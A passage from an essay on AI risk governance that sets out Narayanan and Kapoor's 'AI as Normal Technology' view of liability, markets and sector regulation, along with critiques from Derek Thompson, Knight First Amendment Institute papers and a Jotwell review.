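Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any of this calls for exceptional measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions adapted. In their view, the developers and deployers of AI are primarily responsible for preventing accidents. Market forces will often give them enough reason to do so, and regulation should fill the gaps.

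They think technical safety research has produced many ideas for helping companies make accidents less likely, but looks like a failure when the goal is to guarantee that a future superintelligence will share human values. They are also wary of relying on a human to approve everything an AI system does. Either the human tends to start approving actions without checking them, as happened in effect in Tempe, or the company loses business to a rival with a less safe product.

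Narayanan and Kapoor expect races to the bottom to differ between industries, and would have each industry's regulator deal with its own. Their best evidence is self-driving cars. Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after one of them dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and it fell behind Waymo, which had a better safety record. They believe poor safety contributed to Cruise's failure. The example fits their argument well because passengers and officials could see the crash and knew whose car it was. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although it provides some of the worst examples of competitive pressure.

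Misuse gets different treatment because attackers don't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt a technology. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends making society more resilient so that attacks do less damage. The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who considers AI "abnormal" because some of its risks emerge without even its developers knowing. His point applies at least as well to accidents, because a company can't set aside money for a danger it has never noticed, and its customers can't avoid a product because of that danger.

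Another Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, recommends leaving less to companies. Policymakers would first map the technical and organisational parts of the system that produces a harm, much as Leveson would. Companies that deploy AI would assess the risks of their own uses but not risks to society as a whole, and governments would rely less on developers and deployers to reduce risk on their own.

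"Normal" may be as easy to misread as "accident". A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars review each other's work, predicts that people will misinterpret the label, though in constructive ways. It adds that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept regulation where markets fall short, so a reader who takes "normal technology" to mean that nothing needs doing has misread them.

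Their approach works best when a harm is visible, falls on someone who can complain or sue, and costs less than the company is worth. A warehouse that loses a month of orders can demand compensation and buy a different agent. The approach is weaker when the victim never chose the product, as with Hugging Face, and it does little to prevent a disaster that would cost many times what the company is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor think such catastrophes are unlikely enough that governments should not reorganise policy around them. If they are wrong, no one will find out until the company's incentives have already failed to prevent one.
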